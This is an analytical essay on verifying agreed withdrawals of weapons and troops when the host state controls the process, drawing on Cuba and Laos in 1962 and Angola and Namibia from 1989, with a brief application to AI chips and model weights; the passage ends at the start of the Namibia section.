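# Verifying an agreed handover of controlled assets when the host state's own officials run the process

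## What observers must establish when the host runs the exit

Verifying a handover means establishing from outside whether a party has given up the dangerous assets it agreed to give up, such as missiles, nerve agent, enriched uranium or an army on foreign soil. States seldom let outsiders do the physical work. In a *host-run exit*, personnel of the host state, or of whoever possesses the assets, pack, guard, move or count them while people outside their chain of command watch and report. Such missions date back to at least 1962, and researchers have more recently begun to ask whether similar ones could cover AI hardware and software.

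An observer on a quay might, for example, count crates as a crane loads them onto a freighter. The host's soldiers packed the crates the night before, in a depot the observer has never visited, and closed each with an army seal. The observer counts sixty crates, which matches the packing list, and signs, and the ship sails.

The handover involves four parties. The *host state* is the state where the assets are located, and its officials control access to them and the route out. The *holder* possesses the assets and may be the host itself, a foreign army or a company. The *receiving party* takes delivery at the destination. The *observer*, who is not under the host's command, watches the process and reports on it.

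One state often fills two of these roles. A government that surrenders its own arsenal is both host and holder, as Syria was when its forces moved chemical weapons to the coast in 2014. A government whose army ships its missiles home is both holder and receiving party, so it writes both the packing list and the receipt.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, separates some of these roles in law. Its inspection rules, in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, define a "Host State" as a state with another state's facilities on its territory. The other state is the inspected party and is responsible for those facilities. If the host never joined the treaty, the inspected state must take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. If the host still refuses, the rules on the same site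 require only that the inspected state demonstrate that it took those measures, even though the inspectors get no access.

### What a perfect count leaves open

Before anyone can call an agreement fulfilled, a verifier has to answer four questions:

- Was the *declaration*, the host's or holder's list of its assets and sites, complete?
- Are the items what the list says they are?
- Did they leave?
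- Did they stay gone?

The observer's sixty ticks show that sixty crates left. They do not show what was in them.

Inspectors call a declaration *correct* if the declared items exist and the host dealt with them as it reported, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Checking each requires different work, including different calculations.

Observers can check correctness, meaning that the crates hold what they are supposed to hold, by opening a random sample. Suppose six of the sixty crates hold scrap metal, and the observer may open ten. The chance that all ten are genuine is (54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51), or about 0.32, so the observer has a 68% chance of opening at least one dummy. Opening twenty raises that to 92%. These figures assume that the observer picks the crates. They are lower if a good dummy can pass the test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that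 states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, plans its inspections with the same kind of calculation, and allows for imperfect tests by combining the chance of picking a bad item with the chance of recognising it. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives 90% as a high level of verification, 50% as medium and 20% as low.

If the host kept a sixty-first crate in a barn two hundred kilometres inland, the observer could open every crate on the quay and still have no chance of finding it, because the sample comes from the list and the barn is not on it.

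In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recounts that the IAEA's earlier nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, someone discovered the weapons programme or the state dropped it before it produced a weapon. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger system that followed, which gives inspectors easier access to suspect sites. That is encouraging, but the record can't include programmes that nobody has found.

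A handover is complete only if nothing has been held back, and the evidence for that comes from searching. Baker explains that in the nuclear case, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips, inspectors add their own analysis, and the inspectors then investigate suspicious sites. Even a long search ends in a judgement, and the IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. The best verdict a state can get from the agency is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which rests on inspectors having found no indication to the contrary. How much searching is enough is partly a political matter. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, says the adequacy of verification is "in the eye of the beholder".

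After the items are loaded, observers still need to establish whether they stay out of the country. Ships can turn round, and a host that kept its workshops can build replacements. Nuclear rules offer a partial model for verifying the journey. For larger transfers abroad, the exporting state normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping, and inspectors may measure the material before it leaves. If the material will no longer be under IAEA safeguards in the recipient state, the exporter must also arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer. The recipient's record provides a real check on the exporter's, but only when a second government is involved.

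### The basic tools

A *baseline* is the inventory that observers check before anything moves and then use to count what leaves. Without one, the parties have no agreed record for settling disputes about missing items. In nuclear safeguards, the state supplies the starting list within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, and inspectors then verify it.

*Chain of custody* is an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when, from first count to final receipt. With registered post, for example, everyone who takes the parcel signs for it, so any loss must have happened between two signatures. On the quay, the observer's record begins at the crane, hours after the soldiers nailed the crates shut, so it doesn't cover the packing or the hours in between.

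A *tamper-evident seal* shows whether someone has opened a container, but it does not prevent them from doing so. The IAEA uses passive seals, which inspectors identify by a number and unique markings, and active seals, which have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. Inspectors must also examine the container and the fastening, because someone could get into a crate through a loose back board without breaking the seal. The seals on the quay belong to the army that packed the crates, and the army can make more, so it could open a crate and replace the broken seal.

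Observers have *continuity of knowledge* about an item if their surveillance of it has had no gaps since they last measured it. They can then rely on that measurement, but after a gap they have to measure again. The IAEA takes much the same approach to a broken seal or a blank camera. It does not treat the anomaly as proof that anything is missing, and it settles the question with a new measurement. If the host has already destroyed the item or refuses to allow a new measurement, the question stays open.

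A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit to a site the observers choose, declared or not. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the chemical weapons treaty lets any member state request such a visit to any facility on the territory of another member that it suspects of a violation.

For these visits, the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the copy on the Federation of American Scientists website, gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' warning of the site before the team lands. The state may then take up to 108 hours to let the team in. It need not begin logging vehicles that leave the site until 12 hours after the landing, so a full day can pass between the warning and the start of logging. People and private cars may leave without inspection throughout. These terms are tolerable when the concern is a factory or a hundred drums of nerve agent,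 but they are much weaker when it is something small enough to carry out in a pocket.

*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, aircraft, signals interception and other intelligence tools. A state can use them to count the lorries at a site without the host's permission, but generally cannot see what the lorries are carrying. According to Baker, some nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, with no inspectors on the ground. This approach suited missile silos, which are large and do not move.

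### How control of the exit becomes power

Every tool except the last depends on the host to do something, such as open a gate, stamp a visa or provide a driver. The chemical weapons treaty is a useful guide to the host's opportunities to obstruct, because its drafters tried to limit each one individually. The table draws on the general inspection rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site and the challenge inspection rules that FAS reproduces.

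| Source of control | What the inspected state may do | Limit in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Visas and staffing | Reject a proposed inspector within 30 days, without giving a reason | It may not remove someone from a team once it has notice of the inspection |
| Route and time | Choose the points of entry; drive the team to the site | Every site must lie within 12 hours of a point of entry |
| Escorts and interpreters | Accompany the team; supply interpreters; sit in on interviews | Escorts may not delay or hinder the team |
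| Equipment | Check instruments at the border and exclude any without proper papers | It may not restrict approved equipment |
| Selection of what inspectors see | Cover sensitive objects; negotiate access room by room | Inspectors choose the items to inspect |

The host's control over schedules, interpreters and interviews can distort a finding even if nobody makes a false statement. If the host schedules a convoy for two in the morning, the observer can see little more than tail lights. An observer who does not speak the language hears only what the interpreter passes on, and a storekeeper questioned in front of an official from the capital is likely to answer carefully.

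Security is the hardest of the host's arguments to test. The treaty obliges the inspected state to do everything in its power to keep inspectors safe on the road, and the state can always cite that duty as a reason to delay their travel. If an officer reports mines on the route, the observer usually cannot verify this independently. The delay may be prudent, but it also gives anyone who wants to empty a warehouse time to do so.

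These limits bind states that have joined a standing treaty with a permanent inspectorate. They do not apply to a withdrawal that two governments settle in a week of crisis talks unless the negotiators include them in the agreement.

### Why an honest host wants the same controls

Even a host with nothing to hide would insist on most of this. Few governments can accept foreign officials moving freely through their military depots with their own transport and radios. Safety is another reason, because the people who have handled a nerve agent or a missile fuel for years know how it leaks and burns. The chemical weapons treaty requires inspectors to follow the site's safety rules and forbids them to operate the plant themselves.

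Some secrets also deserve protection for everyone's sake, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, which an inspector could learn and take home. The UK government, describing its joint work with Norway on checking warheads, says that unrestricted access would reveal sensitive national security information and breach both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the spread of nuclear weapons. From 2007 the two countries therefore developed an "information barrier", an instrument that identifies a radioactive source without showing the inspector the detailed readings.

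The chemical weapons treaty handles the same conflict through *managed access*. The host may remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment with a cloth, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it can lift a corner of the cloth or let inspectors look in from the doorway. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

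Still, an observer cannot tell by looking whether a cloth covers a lawful secret or a banned shell. The IAEA lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the known methods of concealment, alongside dummy items, false records and material borrowed from another site for the length of a visit. An observer can therefore infer very little about motive from a refusal alone. The observer can learn more from what the host offers instead, because a host with a real secret and a clean record has good reason to propose some other proof.

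### Chips and weights

An *AI chip* is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, and the largest models need many thousands of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that would-be verifiers start with chips because advanced AI requires them, large clusters are hard to hide, and governments can count and withhold them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. The same is true of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are stored as a file.

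Governments might agree to give up chips for much the same reason they once gave up missiles. Each fears what the other will build and would accept a limit that binds both. One draft treaty already sets out a procedure for gathering chips under monitoring. Governments might also make friendlier deals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider deals in which one state supplies another with chips, or several states pool their resources for a common project. They expect supply deals to fail mainly because the sender fears misuse, and such a sender might well want the right to take the chips back. Model weights could be transferred on similar terms, or a developer might promise to delete a model that other governments consider too dangerous to keep.

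If the sixty crates on the quay held chips, an observer could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a baseline, and might also need to look for others hidden inland. If one crate held a drive with a model's weights on it, the observer could seal the drive, follow it across the sea and watch the receiving party sign for it, but the host could still have an identical file on a server in its capital.

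## Soviet missiles leaving Cuba and foreign troops leaving Laos, 1962

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union promised to ship its missiles out of Cuba, and a fourteen-country agreement reached in Geneva required all foreign troops to leave Laos by 7 October. Both withdrawals were due to take place under international supervision, but the planned inspections broke down in both countries. For Cuba, American and Soviet officials improvised another way to count the missiles, and within a fortnight the US Navy had seen every missile the Soviet Union said it had sent. In Laos the inspectors stayed at their posts but counted almost no troops leaving.

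### A promise that depended on Castro

On 22 October President John F. Kennedy revealed that Soviet missiles were in Cuba. He ordered the Navy to stop further weapons from arriving by sea, an operation he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home.

Kennedy and Khrushchev set out the terms in letters. Kennedy's letter of 27 October covered "all weapons systems in Cuba capable of offensive use". Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, restated the bargain at a meeting on 8 November, which he summarised in the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. The Soviet Union would remove all such weapons and permit appropriate verification, and the United States would then guarantee Cuba against invasion. Khrushchev had also promised that the UN would verify the dismantling of the missile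 sites on the island.

Khrushchev could order the missiles home, but he could not let inspectors into Cuba. The Soviet Union was both holder and receiving party, and its troops manned the missiles, according to *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), a classified CIA study of the crisis. Cuba was the host state, and Khrushchev had not consulted its leader, Fidel Castro, before accepting Kennedy's terms.

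U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, spent 30 and 31 October in Havana trying to win Castro's consent to inspection. He told American diplomats that Castro was bitter at the Soviet Union and ruled out any inspection on Cuban soil by any outside agency, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN, November 1*. Castro held out even though the State Department had already instructed its embassies, in *Circular telegram 807, October 31*, to urge other governments to warn him that they might break off relations.

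The plan also called for Red Cross monitors to check Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. Kuznetsov (1962), the Soviet deputy foreign minister negotiating in New York, reported to Moscow that U Thant now wanted those checks done on the open sea instead of in Cuban ports. Moving checks to the open sea soon made it possible to count the missiles leaving Cuba as well.

### Counting missiles on deck

The count began with photographs of the launch sites. American flights over Cuba, suspended during U Thant's visit, resumed on 1 November with six low-level sorties. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, an official report by the Chief of Naval Operations, states that Soviet crews had dismantled or were dismantling the equipment at every known medium-range missile site, and that the launch pads had apparently been bulldozed. The missiles were gone, and analysts did not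 know where. They could be fairly sure that the sites were inoperable, but someone still had to see the missiles leave Cuba.

Major General Igor Statsenko commanded the Soviet missile division. He wrote in his secret *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962), now in the Digital Archive, that his crews dismantled the launch positions between 29 and 31 October. On 1 November Moscow ordered him to load the missiles on the decks of whatever ships were available and send them off by 10 November.

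Loading the missiles on deck made inspection possible, but there was also a practical reason for it. The CIA noted that none of the large-hatch ships that had carried the missiles to Cuba in their holds was nearby at the time. But Soviet crews also left missiles in the open at the ports when they could have used warehouses, which the CIA's analysts took as one sign that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles leave.

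In Washington, an inter-agency panel set out what an inspection would need and ranked the options in the State Department's *Telegram 1200 to USUN, November 5*. Its first choice was to examine the cargo on the dock before loading, and its second was to put inspectors on board the ships. As a fallback, it would accept observation from a vessel alongside with helicopters overhead, but only if all the equipment lay on or above the main deck. The panel also asked for a loading plan for each ship and drew up a check-off list of eleven kinds of equipment, including missiles, launch stands and fuel trailers. It put limited trust in photographs of crates or empty sites, because someone could falsify the time or place, and it conceded that observers alongside could not exclude "all possibility of spoofing".

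Kuznetsov offered terms close to the fallback. Soviet negotiators would name the ships and let American vessels come close enough to count the missiles. The United States accepted on 7 November. The Soviet declaration listed nine ships and 42 missiles.

The arrangement nearly failed on its first day at sea. The ships did not keep to the agreed route, and Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, told the fleet to stop waiting and find them. On 8 November the destroyer *Perry* asked the master of the *Volgoles* to uncover the missiles, and he refused. Two destroyers trailed the ship overnight, and when one asked again at first light, the crew rolled back the canvas. The master of the *Leninsky Komsomol* at first agreed to uncover only the nose and tail of one missile, then asked Moscow for instructions. About six hours later, the crew had uncovered all eight missiles.

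The ports in the table come from the CIA's study, and the inspection dates come from the Navy's report. Both sources give the same missile count for every ship.

| Ship | Port of loading | Missiles | Inspected at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dvinogorsk* | Mariel | 4 | 9 November |
| *Labinsk* | Mariel | 2 | 9 November |
| *Bratsk* | Mariel | 2 | 9 November |
| *Volgoles* | Mariel | 7 | 9 November |
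| *Leninsky Komsomol* | Casilda | 8 | 9 November |
| *Metallurg Anosov* | Mariel | 8 | 10 November |
| *Ivan Polzunov* | Mariel | 5 | 10 November |
| *Fizik Kurchatov* | Casilda | 6 | 11 November |
| **Total** | | **42** | |

The ninth ship, the *Alapayevsk*, carried troops and vehicles but no missiles.

Under the canvas each missile had an inner weather seal, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Navy not to ask the crews to break it. The observers could therefore confirm only that they had seen 42 sealed cylinders without nose cones. The Soviets could have shipped dummies, but other evidence made that unlikely. The CIA could match, by inference, 28 of the missiles to the launch sites around San Cristóbal and 14 to those near Sagua la Grande.

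It was harder for the Americans to confirm that every missile had left, because no outsider had ever checked an inventory of the missiles in Cuba. On 30 October the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated that the island held 48 medium-range missiles, two for each of the 24 launch positions, and at least 24 of longer range. By that estimate, six medium-range missiles were unaccounted for even if the count of those leaving was perfect.

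The Soviet figure was true. Statsenko, writing for his own superiors, listed the arrivals ship by ship, and they come to 42, including six training missiles. The longer-range missiles never reached Cuba. But his report did not appear in English until 2013. In 1962, to guard against missiles that the Soviet forces might have hidden or might bring back, American officials could only keep photographing the island and asking for UN inspection there, which they never got. In mid-November they decided to withhold the formal guarantee against invasion until they had agreed safeguards against new weapons, so Castro's refusal of inspection also left Cuba without that guarantee.

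The Il-28 light bombers took longer, because the two governments disagreed about whether the agreement covered them. Kuznetsov insisted that they had never been offensive weapons. Mechanics at San Julián airfield went on assembling them in the open, and American photographs showed seven complete aircraft by about mid-November. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine that evening.

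On 5 December Soviet negotiators handed over a shipping list that put 12 bombers on the *Okhotsk*, 15 on the *Kasimov* and 15 on the *Krasnograd*. Crews opened crates at sea so that the Americans could see the fuselages. According to the Navy Department Library, American ships and aircraft had photographed all 42 by 7 December.

The Soviet merchant fleet minister, Bakaev, gave the Communist Party's Central Committee the same total that day. Bakaev (1962) explained in *Memorandum from the Head of the USSR Merchant Fleet* that someone had wrongly registered a forty-third aircraft, an instructional model that Cuba never received. If the list for the Americans had included that entry, the clerical mistake would have looked like a hidden bomber.

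### The warheads nobody counted

When the Navy finished its missile count on 11 November, 98 tactical nuclear warheads were still in Cuba, and nobody in Washington knew. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, established the figures from Soviet military documents. Eighty of the warheads were for the FKR-1, a land-based cruise missile with a range of 111 miles, and 12 were for the short-range Luna rocket. The other six were bombs for Il-28 bombers.

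The warheads were still in Cuba when Kennedy lifted the quarantine. Soviet troops began moving them to the port of Mariel on 25 November, and the freighter *Arkhangelsk* sailed with all 98 on 1 December. American officials learned of them in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, described them at a conference in Havana.

The warheads for the long-range missiles also went unnoticed. The best evidence is that all 60 left on the *Aleksandrovsk*, which departed on 5 November according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012). Twenty-four of them had never been unloaded.

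The *Aleksandrovsk* was not on the Soviet list of ships to inspect because it carried no missiles. The Navy flew a neutron detector over the *Bratsk* and got an inconclusive reading. Further flights over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov* detected nothing, and the Navy cancelled the rest. CIA analysts later suspected the *Aleksandrovsk* because it was the only ship in the build-up that had both left from and returned to a Soviet Arctic naval port, but in 1964 they still could not say whether any warheads had ever been in Cuba.

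Missiles were much easier to watch than warheads. A pilot who flew over the ship *Volgoles* judged the shapes on its deck to be 55 feet long, whereas a warhead fits in a van. On the night of 26 October, Statsenko's men drove warheads some 500 kilometres across the island to the most distant regiment. The writer Michael Dobbs, who later went through the American aerial photographs, found that analysts had never located the bunkers where the warheads were stored.

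Khrushchev sent Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, to placate Castro. On 13 November, Mikoyan told Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. Mikoyan was trying to reassure an angry ally and may have exaggerated. If he was right, the UN inspection that Castro refused would have missed the warheads too.

Counting carriers instead of warheads can still be reasonable if every carrier able to deliver the warheads leaves too. Kuznetsov made a version of this argument on 8 November, saying that warheads without missiles were not weapons, so verifying their removal was pointless. His argument was reasonable for the warheads of the missiles then at sea, but the FKR-1s and Lunas had stayed in Cuba because nobody had put them on the list. American analysts had seen Lunas in photographs as early as 25 October but discounted the possibility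 that they had nuclear warheads. They mistook the FKR-1 for a coastal-defence missile with a conventional warhead.

Kuznetsov also promised only that no warheads "related to such weapons" would remain, and specified that he meant the weapons already on the ships. His promise did not cover the tactical warheads, whether or not he knew about them. Stevenson complained that nobody had mentioned nuclear bombs for aircraft. Six were in Cuba at the time, but he had no evidence to press the point.

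Inspection played no part in the Soviet decision to remove the tactical warheads. Moscow at first meant to keep them in Cuba secretly, the National Security Archive explains, because the understanding between Kennedy and Khrushchev did not cover them. Mikoyan proposed training Cuban troops to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and told his representative at the UN that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Castro was too unpredictable to be given such weapons. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer. Castro replied that the Americans did not know about the weapons and suggested hiding them in caves.

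If Mikoyan had agreed, the American count would have come out exactly the same, at 42 missiles and 42 bombers.

### Laos: fifteen men at the checkpoint

The Geneva agreement of July 1962 aimed to take Laos out of the Cold War by making it neutral. Three factions each held part of the country. General Phoumi Nosavan led the anti-communists, with American support. Prince Souvanna Phouma led the neutralists and headed the new coalition government. The communist Pathet Lao, under Prince Souphanouvong, relied on North Vietnam for support and guidance.

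The existing International Control Commission was to supervise the departure of foreign troops from Laos. Its members were Canada, Poland and India, which chaired it, so the West, the communist bloc and the non-aligned states each had a seat.

The protocol to the agreement allowed the Commission to open an investigation by majority vote but required unanimity for its conclusions, so any one member could block a finding that a party had broken the rules. To investigate on its own initiative, the Commission also needed the Laotian government's concurrence, and the three factions had agreed that the government would decide nothing without the consent of all three. On paper, the Pathet Lao could therefore veto an inquiry into North Vietnamese troops on its own territory, and Poland could veto the conclusions of any inquiry that went ahead.

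In practice the inspectors rarely got far enough for a vote to matter. Each faction kept its own army and ran its own area. On 26 September 1962, American intelligence agencies reported that the Pathet Lao was still refusing access to its areas, although the government had accepted freedom of movement "in principle" (*Short-Run Outlook for the Laotian Coalition Government*, a declassified estimate hosted by the online archive The Black Vault).

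A year earlier, in a cable reproduced in the State Department document collection *September-November 1961*, American diplomats had noted that a Soviet statement on withdrawal included no means of verifying it. They could think of no method that would satisfy both sides except a Commission with adequate terms of reference.

The foreign troops had three official exit points. According to TIME's *Laos*, the American advisers would leave through the capital, Vientiane, and the North Vietnamese technicians serving with the neutralists would leave from the Plain of Jars. Souphanouvong chose the third exit, Nhommarath, in the south of central Laos. His faction had been fighting alongside the North Vietnamese, so their own ally chose one of the places where inspectors would watch for them.

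The Americans left openly. TIME reported that the last of 666 military advisers flew out just before the deadline, with the final 78 boarding four transport aircraft for Bangkok. People boarding aircraft in a capital city are easy to count, but even in this case the published starting figure was imprecise, as the magazine had earlier expected about 800 to leave.

By 26 September the Commission's teams had been able to watch 15 North Vietnamese leave. Later histories commonly give a total of 40 by the deadline. TIME reported an estimated 10,000 North Vietnamese combat troops and technicians in Laos. At Nhommarath the Pathet Lao had shut the inspectors in a fenced compound so that they could not check on the withdrawal at all. The local commander told them the fence was there "to prevent wild buffalo from attacking you."

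The low checkpoint count did not show how many of the 10,000 troops had stayed. American analysts thought that some North Vietnamese had already gone home covertly, without passing a checkpoint, and doubted that the US government could establish by the deadline how many had left. They also believed that substantial numbers remained, and expected many combat units to slip back to North Vietnam or to the border areas, from which they could return quickly. TIME reported that many other soldiers had put on Pathet Lao uniforms or settled in villages.

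Checkpoints can verify a troop withdrawal when the commanders want it on record, as UN observers found when Cuban troops left Angola between 1989 and 1991. In Laos, the commanders of the foreign troops had strong reasons to avoid checkpoints.

### Whether American power explains the difference

The Commission's team at Nhommarath depended on the Pathet Lao for everything, including permission to leave the compound. In Cuba's case, Castro could not stop an American destroyer from drawing alongside a Soviet freighter on the open sea. It also helped that Cuba is an island, so the missiles could leave in bulk only by ship.

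Laos had no equivalent of the open sea, where missiles leaving Cuba could be counted. Outside Pathet Lao territory, the obvious place to count departing soldiers was across the border in North Vietnam, the country that was supposed to withdraw them. According to Gadkar-Wilcox, the Commission's Indian members had struggled since the late 1950s to get information and access there. On the Laotian side, the soldiers' routes home were jungle trails that Major General Reuben Tucker, the head of the American advisory group, described as nearly impossible to penetrate.

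A sceptic could reply that the count in Cuba worked mainly because the United States had an enormous fleet on the spot. The Navy sent 183 ships, eight of them aircraft carriers. American pilots flew over Cuba without Castro's consent, and destroyers and patrol aircraft took several days to track down the *Kurchatov*. A neutral mission with a few dozen observers could not have done that. The threat of force also did much to bring about the withdrawal.

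Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on orders from Moscow, not under force. Anderson advised against using force on the *Volgoles*, and the master of the *Leninsky Komsomol* waited for word from Moscow. Soviet leaders gave the orders because they wanted the quarantine lifted and a guarantee for Cuba, and Washington had made both depend on visible compliance. Kennedy had already ended the quarantine when the bombers sailed, but his commanders kept enough forces ready to reimpose it within 72 hours. North Vietnam had much less to gain from proving that its troops had left Laos, and the American advisers left on schedule without that proof.

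The difference in motive makes it hard to say how much of the contrast between Cuba and Laos came from the place of inspection. The Cuban case alone allows a cleaner comparison, because the same fleet and aircraft were watching all the Soviet weapons during the same weeks. American analysts saw in photographs that Soviet mechanics were still assembling bombers, and Kennedy kept up the quarantine until Khrushchev agreed to remove them. But the analysts did not see the 98 warheads that Soviet troops kept in storage, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine with the warheads still on the island because he did not know they were there.

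## Cuban troops leaving Angola and South Africa leaving Namibia, 1989 to 1991

On 22 December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed a settlement under which Cuba would withdraw its troops from Angola and South Africa would leave neighbouring Namibia, which it had ruled since the First World War. UN observers watched both departures. In Angola, 70 officers recorded 50,000 soldiers leaving, with no serious dispute. The mission in Namibia, which later grew to nearly 8,000 people, began with a week of fighting that it could neither stop nor observe directly.

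### Two exits in one bargain

Cuba had sent troops to support Angola's Marxist government in a civil war against UNITA, a rebel movement backed by South Africa and the United States. Across Angola's southern border, South Africa was fighting the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), whose guerrillas sought independence for Namibia and had bases in Angola. In 1978, the UN Security Council had approved a plan for Namibian elections in resolution 435, but South Africa would not carry it out while the Cubans stayed.

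Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed to both withdrawals in one text, the United Nations' *Agreement among the People's Republic of Angola, the Republic of Cuba* (1988). It required South Africa to remove all its forces from Namibia, and Cuba to withdraw from Angola in stages, with UN verification on site. Angola and Cuba signed a second agreement the same day, which committed Cuba to withdrawing 50,000 troops by 1 July 1991. Its second article, in the copy held by the United States Institute of Peace, let them change those obligations if "flagrant violations" of the three-way agreement were verified, but did not specify who would verify them.

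South Africa had no such clause, but its army and administration in Namibia meant it could slow its own departure. Each side therefore had a reason to let the other see it leave. If Cuba had hidden a battalion in Angola, South Africa would have had grounds to stay in Namibia, and if South Africa had kept extra troops in Namibia, Cuba could have halted its own withdrawal. A negotiating text from the summer of 1988, reproduced by the Wilson Center (1988), had already required a Cuban timetable "acceptable to all parties". It also left Angola and Cuba to request UN verification, so the host state invited the observers.

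South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia faster than Cuba had to withdraw from Angola. South Africa had to cut its force to 12,000 within six weeks of 1 April 1989 and to 1,500 within twelve weeks. The rest had to leave a week after the UN certified the election, which took place that November. Cuba had to withdraw only half its troops by 1 November. South Africa was due to finish while about 25,000 Cubans were still in Angola, so Cuba could halt its withdrawal if South Africa failed to complete its own. Once South Africa's troops had left, it would have little left to withhold if Cuba stopped withdrawing.

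### Seventy observers in Angola

Cuba's ambassador to the UN, Oramas Oliva (1988), asked in *Lettre datée du 17 décembre 1988, adressée au Secrétaire général* for observers to watch Cuban troops board, and replacements arrive, at "certain" ports and airports. The observers would also check, after each deadline for moving north, that no Cubans remained south of an agreed line. Angola and Cuba had already settled these terms with UN officials. The letter included no request to count Cuban troops in their barracks.

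The Security Council created the United Nations Angola Verification Mission, later known as UNAVEM I, for 31 months, until a month after the withdrawal deadline. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar described its methods in *Rapport intérimaire du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification* (1989). An advance party of 18 military observers went to Luanda, the capital, on 3 January 1989, a week before the first 450 Cuban soldiers left from the city's airport. By 1 May the mission had 70 observers, seven from each of ten countries, under Brigadier General Péricles Ferreira Gomes of Brazil.

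Most of the observers worked in teams of eight, keeping watch around the clock at the port and airport of Luanda and at Cabinda, Lobito and Namibe. Two mobile teams handled checks elsewhere. Pérez de Cuéllar had based his estimate of how many people he needed on what Angola and Cuba told him about the ports and airports they would use, and he warned that he might need more if they used others.

The observers recorded arrivals as well as departures, because Cuba was still sending replacements and its soldiers were still coming and going on leave, for medical treatment and at the end of their tours. If 1,000 soldiers sailed in a month and 600 replacements landed, the force had shrunk by only 400. Ferreira Gomes and his staff agreed procedures with the Angolan and Cuban authorities for recording every movement of troops and military equipment in either direction.

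The running totals below come from the Secretary-General's reports and the chart in the United Nations' *Informe del Secretario General sobre la Misión de Verificación* (1989). The total for September 1990 is calculated from later departures.

| Date | Net departures since 10 January 1989 | Agreed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1989 | 4,624 | 3,000 |
| 30 April 1989 | 6,885 | |
| 31 July 1989 | 15,927 | |
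| 31 October 1989 | 25,510 | 25,000 |
| 30 September 1990 | 35,835 | |
| 25 May 1991 | 50,000 | 50,000 by 1 July |

Counting Cuban troops at the ports could not show whether those still in Angola had moved north, so the observers visited places the troops had reportedly left. On 27 October 1989 the Angolan and Cuban authorities confirmed in writing that all Cuban forces were north of an adjusted version of the 13th parallel, and listed the eight towns and the bridge over the Quatiri river that the troops had left. Over the following days three teams went to every place on the list by aircraft, helicopter and road. The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification des Nations Unies* (1989) adds that Ferreira Gomes sent teams to two unlisted towns, Chongoroi and Caconda. None of the teams saw any Cuban troops.

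The two extra visits were the closest the operation came to a challenge inspection. They were a limited test because Angola supplied the aircraft and liaison staff for the southern checks, so it could probably learn in advance where the teams were going.

Once no Cuban troops remained in the south, the mission shrank to about 60 observers. Cuba sped up its withdrawal in April and May 1991. The last 2,910 soldiers left on 25 May, 36 days early according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba to Pull Its Last Troops Out of Angola*. The mission cost $16.4 million net, and the United Nations lists no deaths among the mission's staff.

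### Who checked the 50,000?

The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la Mission de vérification des Nations Unies* (1991) reports a net total of exactly 50,000 departures. This matched the declared total, which the agreement treated as the whole Cuban force. Angola's defence minister and the Cuban commander signed the document certifying that the withdrawal was complete. Ferreira Gomes, the UN's chief military observer, was present but did not sign it.

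The Secretary-General's reports describe no independent count of the Cuban force before it began to leave. The figure for its size came from the bilateral agreement, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pact for Angola Pullout, Namibia Freedom Signed* (December 1988) gave it only as "approximately 50,000". Observers at the ports could not have noticed any soldiers whom that figure left out.

An exact match between the initial force and the number of departures is also a little suspicious. Some soldiers would have died or deserted over 28 months, so a force that began at exactly 50,000 should have produced slightly fewer departures, unless the observers also counted the dead. Most likely the Cubans treated 50,000 as a target and adjusted the size of the last departing groups to reach it. That would have simplified the bookkeeping and is not evidence that they secretly left troops behind.

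The better evidence that the withdrawal was complete is that nobody reported finding Cuban troops afterwards. UNITA and South Africa had good reason to expose any who stayed, and the mission had received no complaint by 6 June, when Pérez de Cuéllar reported. That was only twelve days after the ceremony, though UN observers remained in Angola because the Security Council had just given the mission new tasks there.

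### Namibia under its departing ruler

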